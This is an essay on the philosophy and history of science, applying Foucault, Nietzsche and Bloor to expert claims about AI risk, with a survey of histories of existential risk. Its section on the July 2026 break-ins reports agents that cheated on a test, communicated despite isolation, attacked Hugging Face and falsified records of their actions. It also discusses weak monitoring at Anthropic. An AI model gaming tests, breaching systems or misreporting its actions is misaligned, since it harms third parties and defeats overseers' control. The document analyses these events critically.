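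People in the AI debate draw opposite duties from the same danger. Those who signed the 2023 pause letter concluded that AI companies should stop for a while. In the reply that Mowshowitz reprints, Amodei concludes that a careful company should stay at the frontier, where it can raise standards for the whole industry. Accelerationists also need a "therefore" to get from the benefits of AI to the claim that nobody may delay it.

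A company can also put in writing what it will do in response to a risk estimate. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy originally committed it to slow or stop in certain circumstances. Calvin complained that the third version abandons the unilateral commitments to do so when the company can't give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. So Anthropic still estimates the risk, but its estimates bind it less than they did. The August report also lists updated thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. There may be good reasons to update them, since nobody knew in 2023 where they should be. But when METR says that the models may have crossed a threshold, Anthropic's obligations depend largely on a policy that it wrote and can change.

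Foucault was especially interested in regimes that require people to tell the truth about themselves, as in Christian confession. Anthropic's report contains an odd parallel, a section in which its model Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from its models. This section fits Foucault's description only if Claude has a self to disclose, and the section's existence doesn't settle whether it does.

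### The expert after Oppenheimer

*Truth and Power* also distinguishes two kinds of intellectual. The universal intellectual speaks as everyone's conscience, in the name of justice. Foucault took Voltaire as the model and thought this figure descended from the jurist and reached its fullest form in the great writer. The specific intellectual descends from the scientific expert and acts politically from a particular position, such as in a hospital, laboratory or housing office, using knowledge gained there.

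Foucault suggested that the point of transition was J. Robert Oppenheimer, the physicist who directed the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Oppenheimer could intervene in politics because he had direct knowledge of nuclear weapons and the institutions that made them. Because the bomb threatened the whole human race, he could also speak for everyone. He later opposed a rush to build the hydrogen bomb, and in 1954 the US government revoked his security clearance. Foucault thought this was the first time that political powers had hounded an intellectual for his knowledge rather than his general opinions. Galileo is arguably an earlier case, though Foucault had modern intellectuals in mind.

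Foucault named the computer expert, along with the nuclear scientist and the pharmacologist, as someone whose political responsibilities would grow. He answered three reasons for discounting such people. The first is that specialist matters don't concern the public, to which he replied that the public already knows about them and is involved in them. The second is that experts spread a scientific ideology. He replied that this isn't always true, and that it matters less than the effects of true discourses. The third is that experts serve the state or capital, which he thought showed how strategic their position is.

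The reviewers from METR illustrate his answer. Jurkovic and colleagues had to read Anthropic's internal report, with the company's permission, to learn that its monitoring was weaker than it looked. A critic with no connection to the company would have been more independent but known less. If we ignored everyone a company employs or gives access to, we would lose most of the people who could tell us that something is wrong inside it.

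AI researchers fit Foucault's idea of the specific intellectual when they speak from what their position has taught them, as when an engineer reports that a monitoring system misses certain behaviour. The same engineer speaks more like a universal intellectual when estimating the chance of human extinction, which also depends on politics and economics. Pinker was in a similar position when he signed the November statement, since a psychologist has no special access to Anthropic.

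The comparison with Oppenheimer fails in other ways. When he warned about nuclear weapons, two of them had already destroyed cities, and physicists could calculate what a larger one would do. Nobody doubted that the bombs worked, though it was uncertain whether a nuclear war would kill everyone. AI researchers have no such demonstration for the systems they fear most. They also fear that these systems will act against people on their own, which bombs cannot do.

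The knowledge is also controlled differently. The US government owned Oppenheimer's secrets and guarded them from the Soviet Union, whereas AI companies own theirs and guard them mainly from one another. An AI researcher who dissents is more likely to lose a job than a security clearance.

The comparison with Oppenheimer is weakest for AI executives. Oppenheimer advised against a crash programme for the hydrogen bomb, but President Truman decided to go ahead. Amodei can decide not to train the next model, though he would probably say that a less careful company would then take the lead.

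## Setting aside whether expert claims are true

Philosophers call it bracketing when someone sets aside whether a claim is true in order to study how it works. For example, some argue that a less careful company would take the lead if Anthropic stopped training new models. Somebody could try to find out whether that is true by looking at Anthropic's rivals. A student of discourse would instead ask how the argument became something an executive can say in public and expect people to take seriously.

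Drug trials use a similar method. The doctors who assess the patients often don't know who received the drug. They don't deny that there is an answer, and most of them probably hope the drug works, but they have arranged to do without that information for a while.

An analyst who brackets a claim about an AI takeover sets aside whether it is true, without adopting skepticism or relativism. A skeptic holds that nobody knows or that the evidence is too weak, and a relativist holds that a claim can be true only by the standards of some group. The analyst can still make value judgments, such as thinking that a company should publish the data behind its forecast while leaving open whether the forecast is right.

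### Suspending truth, meaning and legitimacy

Dreyfus and Rabinow identify two ways in which Foucault's archaeology suspends judgment. The first, which comes from Edmund Husserl, the founder of phenomenology, is to stay neutral about whether a statement is true. Foucault added neutrality about whether the statement even makes sense. Their example is Pomme, a doctor discussed in *The Birth of the Clinic*, who described a woman whose inner organs peeled off after she had soaked for ten months. Foucault could study how such a description counted as medicine without deciding whether it meant anything.

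The second suspension is useful for AI because people disagree about whether "the model wants to avoid being shut down" is false or just confused. An archaeologist can record who writes such sentences, and after which tests they write them, without deciding whether a model can want anything.

But the archaeologist still needs some understanding of what the experts mean. Dreyfus and Rabinow point out that someone who doesn't know what a field is arguing about can't tell when two statements make the same claim. In one report, "the model deceived the user" may attribute a plan to the model, while in another it may only describe a misleading answer.

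They also argue that the question of truth returns as soon as we ask whether the archaeologist's own descriptions are accurate. Once Foucault has bracketed truth and meaning, they write, "there seems to be no way to get them back", and so there seems to be no reason to listen to him. Foucault himself admitted that his discourse was "avoiding the ground on which it could find support". This is a serious problem for someone who brackets all claims at once, including their own, but much less serious for someone who brackets one claim for the length of one study. A historian who sets aside whether AI will escape control still asserts as true that certain people signed a certain statement in 2023.

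In the 1978 lecture *What Is Critique?*, Foucault also set aside the question of whether knowledge was legitimate. He thought philosophers since Kant had mostly asked whether our forms of knowledge were legitimate and where knowledge had overstepped its limits. He proposed to study power-knowledge instead, without first sorting claims into true and false or legitimate and abusive. For instance, it was never obvious that madness should be a medical matter, so he asked what had made that arrangement acceptable. By "acceptable" he meant that people accepted it, whether or not they had good reason to.

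Han-Pile, in *Foucault, Normativity and Critique as a Practice of the Self*, distinguishes questions about how something is possible from questions about whether it is permissible. In his lecture, Foucault postpones the second kind, but he is hardly neutral about values, because he describes critique as the art of not being governed so much. He also traces critique partly to people who would not accept a claim just because an authority made it and wanted to judge the reasons for themselves. Anyone who takes that attitude to an AI company's forecast eventually has to examine the company's reasons, and can then no longer set aside whether the forecast is true.

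### Equal curiosity about true and false beliefs

The Edinburgh sociologist David Bloor reached a similar rule in a different way. *The ‘strong programme’ and scientific anti-realism*, a set of slides for a university course, quotes his four 1976 requirements for the sociology of knowledge. The field should look for the causes of beliefs. It should be impartial, explaining true beliefs as well as false ones, and symmetrical, using the same types of cause for both. It should also be reflexive, meaning its explanations must apply to sociology too.

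Bloor objected to histories that explained true beliefs by evidence and false ones by social pressure. A historian of AI who is sure the danger is real can easily do the same, explaining the people who worry by what they have seen models do and the people who don't by their salaries, and a historian who thinks the danger is hype can do the reverse. Both have decided who is right before starting. Bloor's rule requires them to ask about evidence and salaries on both sides. They would have to ask what Andrew Ng had seen and who paid him when he compared the worry with overpopulation on Mars, and the same about Jacob Coxon when he announced his 10%. An explanation that follows the rule also doesn't need rewriting whenever expert opinion shifts.

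Critics have often taken symmetry to mean that all beliefs are equally valid. In *Interview with David Bloor* (Briatte, 2007), Bloor answered that he had asked for equal curiosity about all beliefs, and that the principle presupposes a division of beliefs into true and false. He calls himself a relativist only in the sense that he thinks no scientific knowledge is absolute or final, and he rejects the view that "anything goes".

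He also rejects the idea that evidence doesn't influence what scientists believe, calling it "a completely indefensible reading" of his programme. *The Pendulum as a Social Institution* (Bloor, 2016) calls it a false stereotype that sociological explanations deny the role of the material world. His encyclopedia entry *Sociology of knowledge* (Bloor, 1998) reports the argument that reasoning and sense experience are necessary but not sufficient for scientific knowledge, so conventions and institutions must explain the rest.

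Freedman (2005) describes the programme as exclusively descriptive, meaning that it tries only to explain why people hold their beliefs. But the quality of an experiment can be part of that explanation. If one researcher changed her mind because of a well-designed experiment, a sociologist can report that she judged the design to be good without assessing the design. If thirty researchers in rival laboratories all made the same judgment, the best explanation may well be that the design was good, and a sociologist who refuses to consider this has left out a cause.

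### From leaving truth out to ruling it out

Bracketing goes wrong most often through a short argument that looks reasonable at each step:

1. The analyst decides not to ask whether AI is likely to escape human control.
2. The analyst explains how the claim spread, through donors, training programmes and famous signatures, without mentioning whether it is true.
3. The analyst concludes that truth played no part in its spread.

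The first step is a choice of method, and the second may be accurate within its limits. The third doesn't follow from them. The analyst decided at the start to leave truth out of the explanation, so its absence isn't evidence about the world. Similarly, an economist who studies wages without recording anyone's age can't conclude that age doesn't affect them.

To conclude that an expert claim spread for reasons other than the evidence, an analyst has to stop setting aside whether it is true and show that it would have spread about as far if the evidence had been different. One could look for two warnings with similar donors and similarly famous supporters, only one of which had experiments behind it. If researchers took up both equally, the experiments probably made little difference.

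To explain why a prediction spreads, it is better to ask about the evidence for it than about its truth. An extinction in 2036 can't cause anyone to believe anything in 2026, so in a narrow sense even a correct forecast of it doesn't spread because it is true. Facts about today's models can help the forecast spread, and those same facts may also make it correct.

People who believe the warnings can make the same mistake in reverse. They tell the history of AI safety as a series of experiments, leave out the money, and conclude that money made no difference. Some critics go further than the argument above and infer that the claim is false or unjustified, but inferring this from an idea's origins has its own problems.

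### Evidence from the July break-ins

One of the break-ins of July 2026 shows what bracketing leaves out. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined how AI agents at OpenAI came to attack Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two of the investigators worked for METR and the third for Redwood Research, another AI safety organization. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them, and that about 700 of these joined the attack. The agents had been trying to cheat on a test, and they seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. Some also falsified parts of the record of their actions. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) adds that OpenAI learned of the breach a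 week after it happened.

A student of discourse could describe how all this became an accepted finding, starting with the investigators' reputations and the statement about redactions on the first page. But nobody can use the investigators' jobs to work out how many agents took part. The evidence for that is in more than 70,000 messages and files and about 1,300 transcripts. The investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable, they could not query the main model involved, and their data missed a small part of the activity. We also have to consider the data to decide how much these limitations matter.

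The investigation also contains a small example of when bracketing works. The agents acted on the assumption that a scoring program would check how they had obtained their answers. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had set up no such check. We can use the agents' assumption to explain why they tampered with their records without knowing whether it was true, but we do need to know that to find out whether their cheating could have succeeded.

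Suppose two analysts, Ruth and Daniel, study this investigation and agree on every fact about who spoke and who paid. METR took no payment from OpenAI, but the investigators accepted free use of its models, which they valued at roughly $400,000. OpenAI set the range of dates they could examine and could redact anything that was not already public. Wijk and colleagues wrote that their worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in had affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stood by their conclusions. Ruth and Daniel also agree on how far to discount the report for these reasons.

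Ruth still thinks more capable agents will one day work together against people. Daniel thinks OpenAI accidentally gave many agents impossible tasks, isolated them badly, and can prevent a repeat with better engineering. Neither is wrong about the discourse, and another month spent studying METR's finances wouldn't bring them closer to agreement. They would need to know whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern, whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, and how training had produced the behaviour.

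All three questions were outside the scope that the investigators had agreed with OpenAI. An analyst who asks who sets the terms of an investigation would notice this quickly, which counts in favour of the method. On LessWrong, a reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms and called for the kind of access that the US National Transportation Safety Board gets when it investigates air crashes. Ruth and Daniel could both support that demand, since the answers might prove either of them wrong.

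### When a warning may be urgent

One of the three investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, called the incident "a major warning shot" and said it might be the last. If that is right, a scholar who spends two years studying how such warnings gain authority seems to be neglecting the danger itself.

The usual reply is that bracketing is a temporary division of labour. Some people read the transcripts while others study why the public trusts those readers, and neither job prevents the other. The second job can also help in an emergency, because officials who have no time to check a warning need to know who is reliable. Urgency is also part of what the speaker claims. Someone who says there is no time to examine a warning is asking us to accept it unexamined, and it would be foolish to do that every time.

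Setting aside whether expert claims are true seems right as long as somebody else is assessing them and the analyst says plainly that the question of danger is still open. It works less well for an analyst who also advises governments. An official deciding whether to halt a training run needs an estimate of the danger. If the adviser explains only how the warning became respectable, the official will have to rely on what they already believed.

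### Applying the method to the critics

Bloor required sociology's explanations to apply to sociology itself, because otherwise it would be "a standing refutation of its own theories". The same requirement applies to critics of AI risk talk. We can set aside whether talk of extinction distracts people from present harms, as these critics claim, and ask why people take the claim seriously. Some critics have university posts, compete for grants and write for readers who already distrust technology companies. A memorable acronym like TESCREAL may also have helped their argument spread.

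None of this would show the critics are wrong. To find out whether talk of extinction distracts people, somebody would have to measure, for example, whether legislators spend less time on biased hiring software after a month of headlines about extinction.

Critics can check for double standards by applying their argument to their own views. A critic who uses a donor's money to explain away a safety researcher's alarm would have to accept that a foundation's grant explains away their own lack of alarm. Most critics would object, as the safety researcher would, that they have evidence and that we should look at it.

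Scholars who use Foucault are in the same position, since some of their readers surely enjoy hearing that powerful people's fears come from their circumstances. The work can still have value because readers can check what it asserts. If a historian writes that donors paid for the training programmes, a sceptical reader can ask to see the accounts.

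## Genealogy as Foucault took it from Nietzsche

Genealogy, the kind of history that Foucault took up around 1970, is based on accounts and other old records. In *Nietzsche, Genealogy, History* (Foucault, 1977), an essay first published in French in 1971, he called genealogy "gray, meticulous, and patiently documentary". He credited the method to the German philosopher Friedrich Nietzsche (1844–1900).

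Foucault's description of genealogy as grey comes from Nietzsche's *On the Genealogy of Morality* (1887). Nietzsche's former friend Paul Rée had argued that people first praised unselfish acts because they were useful, then forgot the reason and kept praising them out of habit. Nietzsche complained that Rée was hypothesizing "into the blue". He thought grey, the colour of what a historian can document, should matter a hundred times more than blue. Foucault added that Rée wrote as if words had kept their meaning and people had always wanted the same things.

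### Three German words for origin

Foucault built his essay around three German words usually translated as "origin". *Ursprung*, in the sense he rejected, is a pure beginning that holds a thing's essence. People who look for one expect to find the thing at its truest and best, before later events spoiled it, but Foucault thought historians would find a jumble of unrelated things. He took an example from Nietzsche, who traced the precision of scientific method to scholars' passions, their hatred of one another and their endless arguments. This undignified beginning doesn't make the method any worse, since scholars who hate each other have good reason to check each other's results.

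*Herkunft* means descent, in the sense of family stock. Ten generations back, a person has up to 1,024 ancestors, most of whom never met and none of whom were trying to produce that person. Foucault thought ideas and practices descend in the same scattered way, through accidents, mistakes and reversals. For instance, Nietzsche claimed that scholars get their devotion to objectivity partly from clerks, who kept files, and lawyers, who argued cases. To support a claim of descent, a historian has to show each link, in this case that scholars came from such families or learned such habits, because a resemblance between a scholar and a clerk could be a coincidence.

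*Entstehung* means emergence, the moment when something arises from a contest of forces. Foucault wrote that "no one is responsible for an emergence", because fights often end in ways neither side planned. He also thought that rules have no fixed purpose, so the people they were meant to control can seize them and turn them against their makers. To document an emergence, a historian has to show who opposed whom, what each side wanted and how the result differed from both. Foucault didn't always do this. He repeated Nietzsche's claim that the Reformation broke out where the Catholic Church was least corrupt, because it was strong enough to turn against itself only there. Historians could check this claim by comparing regions, but Foucault didn't do so in his essay.

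### How punishment acquired its purposes

Nietzsche's best example is punishment. He complained that historians of law notice a purpose that punishment serves, such as deterrence, and assume that people invented it for that purpose. He compared this to assuming that the hand came into being in order to grasp. He held that why something arose and what people now use it for are separate questions, and he called this the most important principle for any kind of history.

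Nietzsche therefore distinguished the procedure of punishment, which is fairly stable, from its meaning, which keeps changing. *On the Genealogy of Morality* lists eleven meanings. Punishment has removed dangerous people, paid back victims, frightened onlookers, supplied slaves for the mines, and given crowds the pleasure of mocking a beaten enemy. A single public hanging could do several of these things at once. Nietzsche concluded that nobody can now say for certain why we punish, and that "only that which has no history is definable".

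Nietzsche admitted that he drew his list of punishment's purposes from a small and rather random body of material. The list makes it plausible that punishment has had many purposes, but it doesn't show in what order they came. To establish the order, a historian would need dated sources, such as statutes or judges' remarks, in which people gave their reasons for punishing. Nietzsche also assumed, by analogy with his general principle, that the procedure was older than its use as punishment.

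Nietzsche had somewhat better evidence for a link between guilt and debt. The German word for guilt, *Schuld*, is close to the word for debts, *Schulden*, and an early Roman code, the Twelve Tables, let creditors cut pieces from a debtor's body and did not penalize them for taking too much or too little. The code is good evidence that Roman law accepted bodily harm as repayment, but much weaker evidence of how debtors came to feel guilty. Nietzsche conjectured that creditors accepted this exchange because they took pleasure in making someone suffer.

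### How detention became the standard penalty

In *Discipline and Punish*, Foucault applied the method to the modern prison. He said he had learned its importance less from history than from the prison revolts of his own time. Prisoners were rebelling against cold and overcrowding, but also against model prisons, tranquillizers and psychiatrists, which is hard to explain if prison reform was just growing kindness. Not Even Past's *Foucault on Power, Bodies, and Discipline* quotes his conclusion that the move away from torture was meant "not to punish less, but to punish better".

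Foucault was careful not to exaggerate how bloody the old system had been. At the Châtelet, a court in Paris, judges imposed death in under 10% of sentences between 1755 and 1785, and banishment in more than half. The high court of Flanders passed 39 death sentences out of 260 in the 1720s (15%) and 26 out of 500 in the 1780s (about 5%). These court records are better evidence of practice than the harsh penal code of 1670. They also fit fairly well with the view that punishment became kinder, since executions became rarer before prison became the normal penalty. Foucault replied that judges often added flogging, branding or public display to the milder sentences.

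To trace the prison's descent, Foucault looked outside criminal law, including at the hospitals, schools and armies that used examinations. *Panopticism* (Foucault, 1995), a chapter of the same book, describes an order from the end of the seventeenth century for towns struck by plague. It required officials to close the town, divide it into quarters, put a guardian in charge of each street and make everyone stay indoors. The order shows that officials had thought of confining and watching a whole population for reasons other than punishment, but not that towns carried out the plan or that any prison designer had it in mind.

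On Foucault's account, the prison emerged around 1800. New laws treated punishment as something society did to all its members equally, and made detention the main penalty. Foucault wrote that disciplinary techniques "colonized the legal institution" at this point. The laws can date the change, but they can't show that disciplinary techniques took over the legal institution. For that we would need evidence from inside the new prisons, such as rules that let warders lengthen or shorten a sentence according to a prisoner's behaviour.

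Foucault also presented his history as part of a genealogy of the modern "soul", meaning the inner self that psychologists and teachers try to know and correct. He insisted that this soul was real and that supervision and training kept producing it. So a genealogist can explain how something came into being without suggesting that it doesn't exist.

### What genealogy is not

A historian of ideas might trace the idea of reforming criminals from one treatise to the next. Foucault would object that the techniques for reforming them came partly from people who never read those treatises, and that the word "reform" may have changed its meaning along the way. This is a fair objection to bad history of ideas, though good historians of ideas also watch for such changes.

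The contrast with archaeology is less clear, and scholars disagree about it. Sluga, in *I am simply a Nietzschean*, suggests that both methods deal with historical change but only genealogy tries to explain what causes it. An archaeologist could report that the criminal became an object of medical knowledge in the nineteenth century. A genealogist would also have to identify the struggles that made this happen.

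Genealogy also differs from a search for a hidden founder, such as an official or class that secretly designed the prison to control the poor. Given his view of emergence, Foucault expected no such designer, but that view wouldn't justify ignoring the designer's letters if a historian found them.

Some philosophers write genealogies about people who never existed. Edward Craig imagines a group in a "state of nature" whose members need to tell good informants from bad ones, and he argues that the concept of knowledge would meet this need. Bernard Williams begins his account of truthfulness with imaginary people who have to pool what each has seen, then turns to real history. Historical records can't refute the imagined part of either story, so we have to ask whether all human groups share the need and whether the concept would help them meet it. Such a story can explain why a concept is useful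 almost everywhere, but not why a particular historical change happened, such as why France started filling prisons around 1800.

Genealogies also differ in purpose. Lorenzini writes in *On Possibilising Genealogy* that philosophers usually distinguish vindicatory genealogies, which support a belief or practice, from unmasking ones, which cast doubt on it. Craig's is vindicatory, while Nietzsche's history of morality is the standard example of unmasking. Even so, Sluga notes that Nietzsche didn't think a morality's origin in error settled its value. Colin Koopman and Amy Allen describe a third, "problematizing" kind, in which the genealogist turns a familiar practice into something people have to think about again.

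Lorenzini adds a "possibilizing" kind of genealogy, which recovers how people in the past resisted a form of power that still exists in some version. He argues that these examples show that change is possible and also commit us to carrying on the struggle. The first claim seems right, since a past revolt is good evidence that people could refuse. But people have resisted the abolition of slavery as well as slavery itself, so we need some reason beyond the fact of their resistance to join one group rather than the other.

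### Whether Foucault read Nietzsche correctly

Foucault's main evidence for his distinction between the German words *Herkunft* and *Ursprung* is the preface to *On the Genealogy of Morality*. Nietzsche uses *Herkunft* there for his own hypotheses. According to Foucault, Nietzsche keeps *Ursprung* for a question he had come to find amusing, whether God was the origin of evil. Foucault conceded that Nietzsche returns to using the words interchangeably before the preface ends, and often does so in the main text.

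Salanskis (2023), in *Sur un Foucault authentiquement nietzschéen, ou comment utiliser généalogiquement les mots*, finds no such distinction in the book. He points out that Nietzsche describes one of his most important ideas, his account of how people acquired a bad conscience, as a hypothesis about its *Ursprung*. Sluga makes almost the opposite complaint, that Nietzsche's words are not interchangeable even where Foucault says they are. For example, Nietzsche writes of the long history of the *Herkunft* of responsibility, and Sluga argues that an origin can't have a long history.

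The two critics disagree about the words, but they agree that Nietzsche was looking for the origins of guilt and bad conscience, and that he didn't use *Ursprung* only for other people's foolish searches. This is more damaging to Foucault than the dispute about words. Sluga adds that Nietzsche wanted a complete history of morality, whereas Foucault studied particular institutions in particular periods. He also thinks Foucault misread *wirkliche Historie*. Foucault translated it as "effective history" and contrasted it with the work of traditional historians, but Nietzsche meant real history as opposed to speculation like Rée's.

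Stevens (2003), in *On the Morals of Genealogy*, argues that Nietzsche never recommended genealogy. In her view, he used "genealogist" to mock writers like Rée and wanted them to do history instead. She blames the French philosopher Gilles Deleuze for starting the misreading in 1962. She also objects that people draw an ordinary genealogy, a family tree, to show an unbroken line, while Foucault used the word for a history full of breaks. Nietzsche does say that the existing genealogists "aren't good for anything", but he also says which colour should matter most to a genealogist of morality, which sounds more like advice on how to do the job properly.

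Stevens herself accepts that much of what Nietzsche called history is what Foucault called genealogy, so the dispute about the name doesn't affect the method much. The sharp distinction between the three words is probably Foucault's own. *The Illusion of Influence* (2019) describes Nietzsche's vocabulary as a laboratory in which Foucault developed his own theory, and that seems about right. The principle that a thing's purpose doesn't reveal its origin is clearly Nietzsche's, and it doesn't depend on any of the three words.

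Salanskis thinks Foucault was also faithful to Nietzsche in tracing how words change meaning. Nietzsche noticed that *schlecht*, the German word for "bad", had once described a plain or simple person without contempt. Foucault found that people in the sixteenth century spoke of governing a household, children or a convent, and he used this to investigate how governing became mainly the state's business. Dated uses of a word are good evidence that its meaning changed, but not good evidence of why it changed.

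### Whether genealogists choose their episodes to suit the present

Historians have good reason to worry that a genealogist will start with something the genealogist dislikes today and pick the episodes that make it look bad. If everything has countless beginnings, this is easy to do. A person with 1,024 ancestors probably has both a thief and a judge among them, so a genealogist who wants to discredit the person can report the thief, and one who wants to vindicate the person can report the judge. Foucault added to this worry by writing that the genealogist's view is deliberately "slanted" and by scolding historians who hide their preferences. Readers can allow for a bias that a historian admits, but they still can't see the evidence that the historian left out.

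Habermas, whom Lorenzini quotes, called genealogy "presentistic". Foucault had tried to prevent this charge in *Discipline and Punish*, where he said he was writing "the history of the present" and not a history of the past in terms of the present. The distinction is reasonable. A doctor may investigate a disease because people are dying of it now, but can't count only the patients who support a favourite theory. Genealogists can likewise take their questions from the present, as long as they don't choose their evidence to fit a theory.

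Readers can check this by looking first for documented links, such as an administrator who worked in a plague town and later ran a prison, or a prison rulebook that copied a plague order. A similar layout is weaker evidence, since anyone who wants to keep many people in one place may think of dividing it up and posting guards.

Genealogists should also examine the alternatives that failed. Foucault himself said that genealogy should record what didn't happen, for example that Plato didn't become a Muhammad at Syracuse. Banishment was cheap and was still the Châtelet's usual sentence shortly before the Revolution, so an explanation of why prisons spread should also explain why banishment didn't become the standard penalty.

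A genealogist must be willing to find continuity, whether the subject is prisons or existential risk. Foucault wrote that we must "systematically" dismantle the devices historians use to present the past as a continuous development. But a historian who decides beforehand to find breaks will find them whether or not they occurred. Nietzsche's example of punishment requires some continuity, because the procedure had to last for its purposes to change. Foucault also reported continuity when he saw it, noting that the prisoners of his day were rebelling against physical misery that was more than a century old.

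## What a genealogy of existential risk can show

Scholars have written at least three histories of existential risk, and each leaves a different impression of how seriously to take it. The historian Thomas Moynihan presents the idea of human extinction as one of the great discoveries of modern thought. The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres trace the goals of today's AI companies to transhumanism and eugenics. Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who study existential risk themselves, criticize the field's founding approach.

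### Extinction as a discovery

Moynihan (2020) argues in *Existential risk and human extinction* that people before the Enlightenment could not conceive of human extinction as we do now. Most assumed that nature never permanently loses anything, which historians call the principle of plenitude. Even after astronomers accepted that planets could perish, many people thought humans would survive or reappear elsewhere. Moynihan doesn't count religious prophecies of the apocalypse as an earlier version of the idea, because they end in a judgment that gives history its meaning, whereas after an extinction the universe continues with nobody in it to care.

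Three sciences changed this. Geologists learned that the Earth had a catastrophic past, demographers began to treat humanity as a species that could die out, and probability theory let people calculate how likely remote dangers were. By the 1770s, some people were estimating the odds of a comet striking the Earth and suggesting ways to deflect it. The worry faded in the nineteenth century, when even Darwin expected humans to leave improved descendants. Governments began to make policy about it only after the invention of nuclear weapons.

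Moynihan's strongest evidence is this sequence of dated ideas, which other historians can test by looking for an ancient or medieval writer who described a natural and permanent end of humanity. His account has some features of a genealogy. The idea of extinction descends from several sciences whose practitioners weren't trying to produce it, and it went through a reversal along the way. But he arranges these beginnings into a story of progress, in which humanity comes of age and inevitably discovers that it could die out. This makes his history vindicatory, but only of the general idea. Someone can accept that human extinction is possible and that understanding this was an achievement, but still think AI is very unlikely to cause it.

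Harper (2021), in *Elites Against Extinction*, a review of Moynihan's book *X-Risk*, complained that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book's 424 pages. Eugenics was the movement to improve the human species by controlling who had children, and its British supporters wrote a lot about the survival of the species. In 1923 the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane imagined a future in which growing embryos outside the womb had saved civilization from the high birth rates of "less desirable" people. The biologist Julian Huxley warned in 1936 that humanity would gradually destroy itself without eugenics. Moynihan discusses Haldane but describes his eugenics as a "daring task".

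Moynihan describes the respectable ancestors of existential risk research but leaves out the disreputable ones, which is a serious omission. Harper includes points in the field's favour as well as against it. He calls the aims of today's researchers laudable and points out that Huxley opposed the Nazi programme.

### A line from eugenics to AGI

Gebru and Torres (2024) ask why companies want to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match or surpass people at almost any intellectual task. They attribute this goal to a group of movements they named TESCREAL, an acronym for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. According to Jaiswal's *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2025), Gebru and Torres drew on the writings of leading figures, investigative reporting about projects and money, and histories of eugenics.

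The first link in this genealogy, from eugenics to transhumanism, is well documented. Julian Huxley, who popularized the word "transhumanism", was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, according to the University of Fribourg. Anyone can check that he held this office, so the link doesn't depend on a resemblance between the two sets of ideas.

Gebru and Torres described a later link in a public conversation, whose transcript Truthdig published as *What's Behind the Race to Create Artificial General Intelligence?* Gebru had read what she called the first book on AGI, by Ben Goertzel and a collaborator, and then looked into Goertzel's other writings. Goertzel is a leading cosmist, roughly someone who hopes posthuman beings will spread through space and re-engineer it. Gebru concluded that he wanted AGI to create such beings. Torres added that Bostrom took part in the extropian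 movement in the 1990s and later helped found longtermism.

The evidence is thinner for the claim that these ideologies drive the race to build AGI. Jaiswal reports that billionaires associated with these ideologies have contributed tens of billions of dollars, but also that Gebru and Torres accept that not everyone working on AGI shares these views. Another obvious explanation is that AGI would make its owners extremely rich. Ruling that out would require cases in which companies gave up profit for a transhumanist goal, or evidence that investors without such beliefs stayed away.

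Gebru and Torres group seven movements together, but they look for a tainted source rather than scattered descent. Torres calls transhumanism the "backbone" of the bundle and traces it back to the eugenicists. Other ancestors get less attention. In *Insidious Imaginaries*, Grba (2025) severely criticizes existential risk research, yet he traces the idea of runaway AI to the mathematician John von Neumann, who considered and rejected it in the 1940s, and then to I. J. Good. Neither step in his account involves eugenics. Transhumanists took up the idea later, as part of their hopes for a coming "singularity" of runaway progress.

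This history is hard to use against warnings of extinction for another reason. Torres divides the TESCREAL community into accelerationists, who think AGI is unlikely to kill everyone, and "doomers", who think it probably will. If both groups descend from the same eugenicists, that descent can't explain why they disagree about the danger.

In *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, the writer Ozy Brennan grants that the label helps outsiders. Yudkowsky wants AI research to stop, and the investor Marc Andreessen thinks delay will cost lives, but both assume that human minds aren't unique and that AI will largely determine the future. Brennan objects that people can take part in a conversation built on such premises without holding every belief in the bundle, as some effective altruists do when they worry about AI but reject transhumanism. Brennan also thinks the real disagreement is factual, since anyone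 who expects AI to threaten human survival within thirty years will worry about it whatever their philosophy. Brennan seems right about why people worry, but their philosophy still affects what they want to save.

Silva uses Gebru and Torres's history to argue that the humanity these movements hope to save does not really include Black people. Silva's finding that hardly any AI safety papers mention race is better evidence of neglect than this history, because it concerns what researchers do now. Gebru and Torres also make an argument that doesn't depend on this history. In the abstract of their paper, which the Center for Genetics and Society reprints, they argue that engineers can't properly test a system for safety if nobody has defined what it is for.

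### The papers that founded the field

In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2024) start much later, with three papers Bostrom published in 2002, 2003 and 2013. They call the approach in these papers techno-utopian and say it rests on transhumanism, strong longtermism and total utilitarianism, the view that we should maximize total well-being, including by adding more happy people.

Their best evidence is the wording of the definitions. Bostrom's typology counts a permanent failure to reach "technological maturity" as an existential catastrophe, and by that term he means the highest feasible level of economic productivity and control over nature. A fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major new technology would therefore belong in the same category as extinction in a nuclear war, which most people would probably find strange.

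The approach also gives great weight to very small probabilities. Bostrom supposed a 1% chance that 10⁵⁴ people will live in the future, which makes the expected number 10⁵². Reducing the risk to that future by a billionth of a billionth of one percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰, would then save 10³² lives in expectation, far more than the number of people alive today.

Cremer and Kemp think few people share these values. In one survey, only 23.6% of philosophers accepted consequentialism, the broad family of theories to which utilitarianism belongs. Of 760 members of a transhumanist association who answered a survey in 2007, 90% were men. Neither figure measures what most people think about the far future, and Cremer and Kemp ask for better surveys. They acknowledge that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they worry that a small group's values could determine which risks everyone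 else has to take.

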